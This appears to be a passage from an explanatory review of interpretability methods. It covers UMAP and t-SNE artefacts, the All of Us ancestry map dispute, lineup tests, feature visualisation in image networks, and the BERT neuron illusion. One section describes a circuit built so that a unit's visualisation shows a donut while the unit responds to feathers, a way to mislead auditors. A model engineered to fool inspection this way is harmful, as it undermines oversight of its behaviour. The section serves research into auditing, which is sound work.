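The opposite result, which is more worrying, came from points drawn from a single three-dimensional normal distribution. The maps hardly changed between runs. The median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to any one run, and all of them showed dense and sparse patches that the distribution doesn't have. The patches came from chance variation in the sample, and every run reproduced them because every run used the same sample. This fits with Irizarry's experiment, in which he got a different map each time he drew new points from the same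 distribution.

Repeating the run therefore tests only the program's random choices. Testing the pattern requires changing the data too. Before each run, Nylund and colleagues add a little random noise to the data or leave out some of the points, and they then take the median position of each dot across runs. Noise of 1% to 5% reduced the spurious patches without lowering standard measures of map quality much. Larger amounts blurred the relations between close neighbours, which are the most useful part of the map.

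### What scientists do with the maps

Cashman and colleagues read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that showed a two-dimensional reduction of a dataset, and recorded how the plots were interpreted. The most common use, in 46 papers (65%), was to compare clusters. In 34 papers (48%), the authors gave meaning to whole regions or axes of the plot. Only five papers discussed outliers.

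These figures do not mean that 65% of the papers were wrong. Most of the 71 used PCA, where each axis has a definite meaning and a distance on the plot is at least a true distance along two directions. The same habits are much more harmful with a t-SNE or UMAP map, and Cashman and colleagues found that misinterpretation was common, especially when plots were read visually.

They also found many papers using a plot as an informal statistical test. A researcher colours the dots by a known category, sees the colours separate, and concludes that the measurements contain enough information to tell the categories apart. One chemistry paper tried to distinguish species of turmeric by their chemical profiles. PCA didn't separate the species clearly, which the paper reported without showing the plot. A supervised method, which is given the species names and looks for directions that separate them,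 then did separate them. Supervised methods can often separate groups because they are given the labels, so the second plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Seeing the omitted PCA plot would have made readers more cautious.

People also commonly checked a map against known groups and then used it to look for new ones. A biologist might confirm that healthy and diseased cells fall in different places and then start interpreting the smaller clusters within each group. The check supports only the division between healthy and diseased cells, because a map can show that division correctly and still show gaps within each group that come from noise.

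### The map of the All of Us genomes

In February 2024 a map of this kind caused a public dispute. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024), published in *Nature*, described the first 245,388 genomes from this US programme, which aims to collect health data and genomes from at least a million people. The paper included a map made with UMAP and coloured by participants' self-reported race and ethnicity. The colours appeared to form distinct islands.

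*‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race* (Kozlov, 2024) reported the reaction to the figure. Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory feared that many people would take it as support for the view that race and ethnicity closely follow genetics, and would "build castles in the air from all this". Alexander Bick, one of the paper's authors, conceded that the figure "fell short of our intended goal" but defended the analysis.

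Many Americans have ancestors from more than one continent, and this mixing is additive. If a population gets 80% of its ancestry from one source and 20% from another, the frequency of each genetic variant will be roughly the 80:20 weighted average of its frequencies in the two sources. On a PCA plot, people with different mixtures lie along a line between the source populations. UMAP preserves each person's nearest neighbours but does little to keep that line in one piece, which is a reason to distrust it here.

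Irizarry demonstrated this on a smaller public dataset with British, Spanish and Nigerian samples and two US groups, African Americans and Puerto Ricans. UMAP put the US participants into two separate clusters, with a few people from each group in the other group's cluster. PCA on the same genomes showed no such division. Both groups spread out between the European and West African samples, with African Americans closer to the West African end on average. From the UMAP plot alone, a reader might have suspected that the few people in the other group's cluster had misidentified themselves.

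*Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program* (Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 230,016 of the programme's genomes with PCA and direct estimates of each person's ancestry. It found gradients within and across the racial and ethnic categories instead of discrete clusters. Participants who identified as Black or African American had 83% African ancestry on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and about 1% had mostly European ancestry. Hispanic or Latino participants covered nearly the full range of mixtures of African, European and Native American ancestry. About 93% of the genetic variation lay within the categories.

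PCA can also hide gaps because it discards most dimensions, and its results depend on who is in the sample. But the ancestry estimates show the same broad variation, so the evidence against the islands doesn't depend on one PCA plot alone. The original map was partly right, since self-reported race correlates with ancestry and dots of one colour are often neighbours in the data too, but the map added the empty space between the colours.

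### Hiding the real plot in a lineup

The lineup protocol, which Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed in 2009, is a way to test whether a pattern in a plot is more than people would see in noise. It is named after the police lineup and resembles the word intrusion test for topics, with plots in place of words.

*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol that combines a null comparison with blind rating. The analyst first states a null hypothesis, such as "these two variables are unrelated", and uses it to generate m − 1 artificial datasets. The analyst then makes a null plot from each one, using the same plotting procedure as for the real data. The real plot goes at a random position among the null plots, and the analyst removes any labels and legends that might give it away. Someone who hasn't seen the real plot then looks at all m plots and picks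 the one that looks most different.

The error rate follows from symmetry. If the null hypothesis is true, the real dataset comes from the same process as the artificial ones, and nothing about its plot marks it out. The observer then has a 1/m chance of picking the real plot, however they choose, even if they always pick the top left corner or the plot with the most clumps. With 20 plots this chance is 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a correct pick by one observer is enough to reach it.

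With more observers, the analyst counts how many pick the real plot. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) defines the p-value as the probability that at least that many would do so if the null hypothesis were true. If N observers choose independently, and x of them pick the real plot, the probability is

p = Σ (from i = x to N) C(N, i) (1/m)ⁱ (1 − 1/m)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of N.

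Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014), in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, give an example from the 2012 US presidential election. Each plot showed the two candidates' margins in every state as a pair of towers. One plot used the real results, and 19 used results simulated from the final polls with a margin of error of 5%. The null hypothesis was that the results were consistent with the polls. Of 72 observers, 12 picked the real plot. If they had all been guessing, an average of 3.6 (72/20) would have picked it, and the probability of 12 or more doing so would have been about 0.0002.

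The published p-value is 0.0077, more than thirty times larger, because it doesn't assume that the observers' choices were independent. All 72 people looked at the same 20 plots, so their choices could be related even if they never spoke to each other. Under the null hypothesis, the real plot still has a 1 in 20 chance of being the oddest. If everyone judges oddness the same way, they will all pick it when it is. In that extreme case 72 observers give no more evidence than one, and p can't fall below 0.05 however many people the analyst recruits. Real observers agree only partly, and Majumder and colleagues' calculation allows for this. Another remedy is to give different observers different sets of null plots (Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues, 2018, *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read*).

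Sixty of the 72 people picked some other plot, so the difference was detectable but not obvious. The result also depended on the null model. A conventional simulation test based on the same polls gave a p-value of 0.053, and one based on another organisation's poll averages found no inconsistency. Rejecting a null hypothesis rules out only that account of how the data arose.

Researchers have tested lineups most thoroughly on plots of regression errors, where conventional tests exist for comparison. Li and colleagues found that the conventional tests indicated a problem almost twice as often as people did. They count this in favour of the human observers, since many of the extra detections were departures too small to matter. Some people are much better at the task than others. In Majumder and colleagues' experiments, practice made observers faster but no more accurate.

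### A null plot for an embedding

The protocol can be applied to maps of embeddings, such as the UMAP maps that researchers have drawn of sentences in the language model BERT. The difficulty is choosing the null data, because "these clusters are real" can mean several things.

If the claim is that the embeddings form separate groups at all, a reasonable null is one continuous cloud with the same number of points, average and correlations between dimensions. The analyst draws 19 such clouds from a normal distribution and maps each with the same settings and a new random start. UMAP will produce patches and gaps for these too, as experiments by Irizarry and by Nylund and colleagues show, and the observer has to find the real map among them. Shuffling each dimension separately across the items would give a weaker null, because it destroys all correlation between dimensions. Almost any trained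 model's embeddings would stand out against the shuffled data, with or without clusters.

If the claim is that training created the clusters, the null maps should come from untrained copies of the network, given the same sentences. These maps may also show clusters, since sentences that share words can get similar embeddings even from random parameters. An observer who can't tell the trained network's map from the null maps has no grounds for saying that training created the clusters.

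People often claim that the coloured categories in a map, such as topics or parts of speech, match its clusters. An analyst can test this by permutation, shuffling the category labels among the dots. This keeps the number of dots of each colour but breaks any link between colour and position. t-SNE and UMAP in their usual form don't use the labels, so the layout can stay as it is. A supervised method uses the labels to build the map, so the analyst has to shuffle them first and then run the method again. Li and colleagues mention a published study in which a supervised projection showed separate groups of genes, although the groups did not differ in how active the genes were. Shuffled labels would have produced much the same separation.

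Permuting the colours would not have settled the dispute over the All of Us map, which was about its gaps. Ancestry and self-reported race are correlated, so the real map would have stood out at once from 19 maps with scrambled colours, and a careless reader could have taken this as proof of distinct genetic groups. A null for the gaps would be simulated genomes from people whose ancestry varies smoothly, with the same range of mixtures in each group. If UMAP separated these into clusters too, observers would have trouble picking out the real map.

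A lineup also can't recover information that the drawing method discards. Bergam and colleagues' impostor has barely separated clusters but the same t-SNE map as the real cells, so it would do equally well in any lineup. The analyst has to measure how far apart the groups are in the original space, for instance by computing the silhouette score on the embeddings.

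## Units in image networks: how much pictures tell people about them

Researchers can inspect image networks through pictures, which seem easier to interpret than word lists or dots on a map. Much of the research is on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations with one value per position. Researchers usually treat a whole channel as a unit and average its grid to get one number per image.

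Researchers can illustrate a unit with the photographs that activate it most, or with an artificial picture computed to maximise its average activation, a method called feature visualisation.

### Drawing what excites a unit

Feature visualisation, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, resembles training, except that the network's parameters stay fixed and the picture changes. The program starts with random noise, x. It calculates the gradient of the unit's activation a(x), which measures how much the activation would change with a small change in each pixel. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

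x ← x + η ∇a(x)

where η is the size of the step. It repeats this many times.

Without constraints, this procedure produces pictures that look like noise, because networks respond strongly to many patterns that people can't recognise. Designers therefore add regularisers, which push the program towards legible pictures. The simplest kind is a penalty R(x), which might measure how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ. The program then maximises a(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the penalty's weight.

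*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) lists the other common remedies. Some methods blur the picture as they adjust it. Others shift or rotate it at random, so that a pattern has to excite the unit in slightly different positions. A popular method by Chris Olah and colleagues (2017) adjusts the picture's component waves instead of its pixels. MACO (2023) fixes the strength of each wave at its level in a typical photograph and adjusts only how the waves line up.

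All these rules are there to make the pictures look better, but they may also change what the pictures show. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) found that pictures made with Olah's method nearly always excited a unit about ten times as strongly as the top photographs did. When the program was stopped at the level that photographs reach, the pictures had little contrast and hardly resembled anything. The legible pictures therefore show the unit far outside its normal range.

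The argument for artificial pictures is that photographs contain details the unit doesn't respond to. If the photographs that activate a unit most all show dogs' faces, the unit may respond to the whole face or only to the eyes, and viewers can't tell which. A picture that starts as noise and is adjusted to raise the unit's activation should contain only what raises it.

### Units and random directions

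Researchers also disagreed about whether single units were the right thing to inspect. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) write φ(x) for the list of a layer's activations on image x. Inspecting unit i means finding the images with the highest φ(x) · eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. They replaced eᵢ with a random vector v, which mixes all the units in random proportions, and looked at the images with the highest φ(x) · v.

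"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) compared the images that most strongly activate single units with those that most strongly activate random directions in the space of activations. It did this for a network for handwritten digits and for AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs. The top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. The paper concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and that individual units have no special role.

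Their evidence was a few rows of images, which they judged themselves without a score or blind rating. The top images for one unit were nearly all 2s, and they labelled the unit "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". The top images for one random direction were also 2s, and they labelled the direction "lower left loop". Any ten handwritten 2s have several strokes in common, so a viewer looking for a shared property will find one.

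Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer with a dataset in which people had marked 1,197 visual concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. The concepts include objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, the method finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It then marks the regions above the threshold and compares them with the regions that people marked for each concept:

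IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, people marked 200 as "lamp", and 60 pixels are in both sets. Together the sets cover 240 pixels, so their IoU (intersection over union) is 60/240, or 0.25. The method counts a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if their IoU exceeds 0.04, a lenient standard. A layer's readability is the number of different concepts that have a detector in it.

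Bau and colleagues then rotated the axes of a 256-unit layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They multiplied the activations by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves all distances and angles but makes each axis a mixture of the old units. The network still gives exactly the same answers if the next layer first applies the inverse rotation. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, found a significant drop in two further AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects.

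Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images that activated each direction most. Those images can easily come from one group of similar images even if the direction responds to a jumble of things at slightly lower activations. The same problem appears with random directions in the language model BERT. Network Dissection uses a much wider band of activations and requires a match with a named concept. An 80% drop also leaves a fifth of the concepts, so some random directions still match one. Szegedy and colleagues found readable random directions, which Bau and colleagues showed are much rarer than readable units.

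Network Dissection gives a unit a low score if the unit's concept is missing from the dataset. Its labels also need checking. Among units for which people had already agreed on a label, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of the labels written by people.

Even if units are better than random directions, other directions may be better still. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, grouped the activations of one network layer into clusters and used the cluster centres as directions. They scored each direction with an automatic measure of the visual similarity between its top five images. The cluster directions scored higher than the units. This fits the superposition hypothesis, which holds that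 a network encodes more features than it has units, so features have to share units. However, a direction scores well when its top images look alike, and that kind of similarity also misled viewers of the digit rows.

### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

Borowski and colleagues tested whether pictures help people predict a unit's behaviour. A participant sees nine pictures that strongly excite the unit and nine from the opposite end of its range, then two new photographs, one from each end. The participant has to pick the new photograph that excites the unit, and guessing would be right half the time. Participants never have to name what the unit responds to.

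The network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which many researchers regard as unusually easy to interpret. The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with such networks, and 45 units. Participants were right 82% of the time with artificial pictures from Olah's method and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which the study had included as a simple baseline. With the photographs they were also more confident and, when correct, about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference pictures they did little better than guessing.

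The second experiment had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and covered 80 units. It varied the number of reference pictures and whether they included pictures that activate the unit least. Participants did better with photographs than with artificial pictures in every version. When the only reference was one strongly activating picture, they were right 73% of the time if it was a photograph and about 65% if it was artificial. With all eighteen reference pictures, they were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with artificial pictures. Experts did no better than lay people (p = 0.44), so knowing how a network works apparently doesn't help with this task.

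Participants could answer correctly without correctly interpreting the unit. Several said that the low-end pictures were crucial, because they could sometimes recognise the photograph that did *not* excite the unit and choose the other. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants got an item right, and couldn't see how the participants had done it.

### Hand-picked units against random ones

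The first experiment also directly tested the effect of cherry-picking. Nine of the 45 units were hand-picked for being easy to interpret, and the other 36 were chosen at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant for artificial pictures (p = 0.18) or for photographs (p = 0.59). Borowski and colleagues concluded that hand-picking is a minor concern.

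This is weak evidence that hand-picking is harmless. With nine hand-picked units, one answer changes a participant's score by 11 percentage points. Ten participants gave 90 answers on these units for each kind of picture. Even if all 90 were independent, a score of 85% would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. An appendix reports that when the two kinds of picture are analysed together, participants do score higher on the hand-picked units (p = 0.035). The paper describes this effect, if real, as small.

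The new photographs also came from the extremes of each unit's range, and the one that excited the unit was always among the top 110 of 50,000 images. This makes the task easy for almost any unit. With photographs as references, people were already right 92% of the time, which left little room for hand-picked units to do better. A hand-picked unit's advantage may be that it responds to the same thing over its whole range, which a test using only the extremes would miss.

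Finally, people in the experiment were not asked to say what a unit stood for. Two units can be equally easy to predict from colour or texture even if only one has a clear label.

### Covering part of the picture

If artificial pictures isolate the cause of an activation, they should help people predict what happens when that cause disappears. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. People had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

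The study recruited 323 crowd workers, and each saw one kind of reference picture or none. Those with artificial pictures were right about 67% of the time, and those with photographs or a mixture did equally well. Workers with no references reached 60%, since they could guess what mattered from the two copies. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible was right 63% of the time. The two lead authors also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers.

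The artificial pictures added about 7 percentage points and had no advantage over photographs on the task that should have suited them best. The patch had a fixed size and shape, so it couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered. A finer intervention might show a larger benefit.

### Bigger networks and harder questions

InceptionV1 was already old by then, and larger networks might have had enough units to represent each feature with its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the two-choice task on 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

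With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and no network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. People did worse with artificial pictures for every network.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the questions harder for two of the networks. They kept the same reference pictures but took the new photographs from slightly less extreme parts of the unit's activation range, starting at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still excites the unit more than 99% of all images do. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to guessing when they were artificial pictures. Units that were easy in the original task were not always easy in the harder one. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This is evidence against the possibility that a unit responds to one thing at the very top of its range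 and another below it, which would have made the harder questions unfair.

This result matters for any conclusion drawn from top-activating examples. People who have studied the images that activate a unit most can recognise more such images, but they know much less about how the unit behaves on other images that activate it.

### A donut for a feather unit

In all these experiments, the pictures came from the unit's normal behaviour, but they don't have to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) modified a network so that one of its units responded to feathers in photographs, but visualising the unit produced a picture of a donut.

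The trick depends on the fact that a visualisation begins as noise and never looks like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for visualisations at any stage, and was right 99.5% of the time. They combined it with an existing feather unit F and an existing donut unit D:

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. Gradient ascent on A therefore follows the donut unit from the first step.

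They did the same for every unit in the last layer, and could also make the units display an arbitrary image such as the Mona Lisa. Scrambling the visualisations of the whole layer only reduced accuracy on photographs from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needed no classifier, added units that stay inactive on all photographs and become active only at the much higher levels that visualisations reach. All 512 units of one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

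Someone has to build these circuits on purpose, so they mainly concern an auditor who inspects a model supplied by another company. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They visualised the output units, each of which stands for a known class, and compared the activations that these visualisations and photographs produced in earlier layers. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two-thirds of the network, its activations were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

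They also proved that knowing which pictures give a unit its highest and lowest activations, 1 and 0, doesn't guarantee a better prediction of its activation on a new picture than guessing the midpoint, 0.5. This is because many functions share those two extremes but differ everywhere else. Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't help. A better guarantee requires very strong assumptions, for instance that the activation is a straight-line function of a single input.

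The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. People in the two-choice experiments did get useful information from visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the pictures are useful and recommend them for forming hypotheses, which other methods should then confirm. Photographs are a natural choice for confirming them, but the paper cites later work showing that an adversary can manipulate a unit's top photographs too.

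### What newer studies found

The networks in these experiments are all old now, and on newer architectures the older drawing methods tend to fill the picture with repeated fragments. Görgün and colleagues replace activation maximisation with a program that adjusts the picture until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real images. These are either images of the relevant class or the patches that activate the unit most strongly.

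The new pictures are far more recognisable. For one large vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, a separate model identified the intended class from 68% of the new pictures, against 4% for MACO. In a study, 58 people also rated the new pictures higher and described them more accurately. However, in part of the study people judged how well a picture matched the patches that most excite a unit, and the method builds its pictures from such patches. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the real images rather than the unit.

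In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that people can beat chance on the two-choice task even when the example photographs contain almost no information about the unit. They ran a null comparison on two of the networks from the 2023 study, replacing the nine top photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but people were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because they could rule out the wrong answer. ResNet-50 had originally scored higher, at 83% against 80%, but the transformer gained more over its null baseline, at more than 26 points against 23.

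Colin and colleagues therefore used tasks that people could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. People studied the photographs that most activated a feature, with heatmaps marking where it was active, and an artificial picture. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The researchers took the features from sparse autoencoders and selected those that contributed most to the model's classification of a fixed set of 559 images, regardless of how the features looked. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

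The study compared two transformers trained on labelled photographs with four newer models that many other systems build on. In this table, a location score of 50 is chance level, agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were, and confidence is rated on a five-point scale.

| Model | Training | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
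| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four newer models were harder to read than ViT-B, the older model of the same size. Across the six models, readability had no significant correlation with performance at classifying or segmenting images. Readability was higher in models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions, although six models is a small sample for a correlation. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they located them least accurately and agreed about them least. Confidence was therefore a poor guide here, which matters because researchers rely on it when they inspect a feature alone.

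Clicking and describing tasks test whether people understand when a feature is active, but not what the model does with it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also changed the activations of features in vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, and observed the effect on classification, segmentation and image-text tasks. The outputs changed in ways that fitted people's interpretations of the features, which is good evidence that the models use those features. But researchers had to search by hand for features they could manipulate, so the experiments don't show how many features would pass the same test.

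## BERT neuron 221: one neuron, three readings

The photographs that excite a unit most tell people little about how it responds to other images. In a language model, a change of dataset can replace the reading altogether. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed this with a single neuron. (Tolga Bolukbasi had also led the 2016 study of prejudice in word vectors.)

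BERT is a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018 and trained to fill in words missing from a text. The version in this experiment turns each sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers, each treated as a neuron.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" took each sentence's embedding from the model's last layer, at the [CLS] token that opens every input. To find a neuron's top-activating sentences, it sorted a dataset by that neuron's activation and kept the ten highest. For random directions, it sorted by the dot product of each embedding with a random vector, as Szegedy and colleagues had done with images.

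The first dataset was 164,246 questions from the website Quora. The questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs, for example "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" Someone who looked only at these questions would have labelled the neuron "song titles", or perhaps named it after the form of the question.

Among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, those that most activated neuron 221 opened with a date and recounted an event. One described a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940, and another described the football club Everton discussing a new stadium in June 2006. When the same model was given sentences from online novels, the top sentences for the neuron showed people handling objects, such as one character pulling a document from a briefcase and another taking a walkie-talkie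 out of a coat. Bolukbasi and colleagues add that many other neurons behave similarly.

### Reading ten sentences without knowing their source

To find out how common this was, they collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia question-answering sentences, a random sample of Wikipedia and the novels. Two annotators then judged each set of ten sentences, all from one corpus. Some sets contained the top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some contained the top-activating sentences for a random direction, and some contained random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

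A pattern could be any property that sentences in the set had in common, such as a topic, a phrase or their length.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top-activating sets also covered more of the ten sentences. The average was 6.8 for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with about 5 for the random sets in which annotators found a pattern.

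The disagreements matter because people often inspect neurons on their own. If one annotator in each split pair saw a pattern, a single annotator saw one in about a third of the random sets on average (9.5 out of 29). Requiring both annotators to see a pattern therefore removed more than half of these false alarms.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the paper gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by roughly 20 percentage points either way. The gap between these two rates and the rate for random sentences is much too large to be sampling error.

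Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning should have only one. This average is less reliable than the percentages because the counts for the separate corpora add up to 25 neuron sets, so it is unclear how many neurons the annotators saw in more than one corpus. A single set could also contain several patterns.

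### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes: each corpus covers a narrow range of English, BERT places similar sentences close together, and annotators sometimes see patterns that are not there.

Their UMAP plot of the embeddings showed a separate cluster for each corpus, but UMAP can show gaps that aren't in the data. More convincingly, a linear classifier using the embeddings themselves could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy.

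The illusion can be drawn on a sheet of paper, with the neuron's activation increasing from left to right. The Quora questions form a cloud near the top, and the sentences from novels form another near the bottom. Within each cloud, similar sentences lie in clumps. A corpus's top-activating sentences are those at the right-hand edge of its cloud. If that edge has a clump of questions about songs in the upper cloud and a clump of people reaching into their pockets in the lower one, each list of top sentences has a clear theme, even though songs and pockets do not generally become more common from left to right. A different direction across the sheet would have other clumps at the edges, with themes just as clear, so random directions can look as meaningful as neurons.

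The same sheet illustrates the paper's three kinds of concept. A global concept becomes more common from left to right wherever one starts, while a dataset-level concept does so only inside one cloud. A local concept is a clump of similar sentences that doesn't become steadily more common in any direction.

To test whether annotators were responding to clumps, the researchers measured how close the top-activating sentences were to one another and to their nearest neighbours in the full 768-dimensional space. If the top sentences all come from one clump, the two distributions of distances should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators saw a pattern and 0.010 for the others (p = 0.0004). The paper concludes that the patterns arise mainly from clumps. The difference supports clumps as a cause, but both scores are so low that "mainly" seems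 too strong.

A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, which are unlikely to all represent rap lyrics. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of all the top-ten places. But removing the farthest 1%, or even the farthest 10%, did not eliminate the illusion.

Annotators differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

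BERT does have some global directions. The researchers divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common words and symbols occurred in each fifth. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily in all four corpora. If the five frequencies were randomly ordered in each corpus, this would happen in fewer than one in ten million pairs. But the words and symbols whose frequency most often changed steadily include "can", "is", "are", "was" and the quotation mark. A reader looking for a theme in ten sentences is unlikely to notice a small change in how often they contain "was".

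### What blind rating could not catch

The blind rating succeeded in guarding against readers who see patterns in anything. Pairs of annotators agreed on a pattern almost six times as often in the neurons' top sentences as in random ones. The patterns were real, since the Quora sentences were about songs.

The error is to go from "these ten sentences are about songs" to "this neuron responds to songs". The second claim covers every sentence the model might receive, but the annotators saw sentences from only one corpus at a time. More annotators would not have helped, because they would have agreed that the Quora sentences were about songs and made the label look more secure.

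Held-out examples might not have helped either if they came from the same corpus. A dataset-level concept can predict a neuron's activation on new Quora questions and still fail on novels. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, warns that checking explanations only on the distribution they came from can create an illusion of understanding. It recommends testing them on data where the supposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should not.

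The comparison with random directions is a stricter null comparison than the one with random sentences. It shows that a clear theme in the top ten is no evidence that a neuron is special. Neurons may still be more meaningful than random directions, and studies of image networks reached different conclusions about this depending on how much of a unit's range they examined.

### Broader corpora and narrower neurons

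One remedy is to use more varied text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) cites the BERT result as a reason to choose the dataset carefully or confirm an explanation on several datasets. *NeuronScope* (2026) combines chatbot conversations with web text to find the examples that most strongly activate neurons in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

Combining corpora can hide differences between them. In the BERT study, the top-ten activations from two corpora covered overlapping ranges in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, every top-ten sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. A combined top-ten list would then have left out the second corpus's sentences, and with them the evidence against the first reading. Anyone who combines corpora should also look at the top examples from each one separately.

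*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) argues that its approach may avoid the illusion. It studies "next-token neurons" in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia. The output weights of such a neuron closely match the embedding of one word, so its activity helps the model predict that word next. The top-activating prompts came from the Pile, a dataset that includes code, books and academic writing. Every set of prompts examined came from at least two of the Pile's component collections, and most came from four or more.

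The argument about the neurons is stronger than the one about the corpus. Researchers can identify a next-token neuron from its weights alone, so that part of the reading can't depend on which examples they saw. But the argument applies only to next-token neurons, and Neo and colleagues concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text.

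Their other explanations were not very accurate, despite the varied text. They had GPT-4 explain when particular attention heads (components that carry information between words) activate these neurons. On new prompts, the explanations for the largest GPT-2 model they tested scored about 0.575 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Tests on newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether findings about neurons or features hold on other data, but none repeats the 2021 annotation study.

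Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question can be answered from the information given. They chose features using one dataset of passages and questions, on which the best were right about 80% of the time. Some of these features also worked well on equations with missing values but did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The original search had missed other features that worked on the yes-or-no questions. A researcher who started with a different dataset would therefore have given the label "answerable" to different features.

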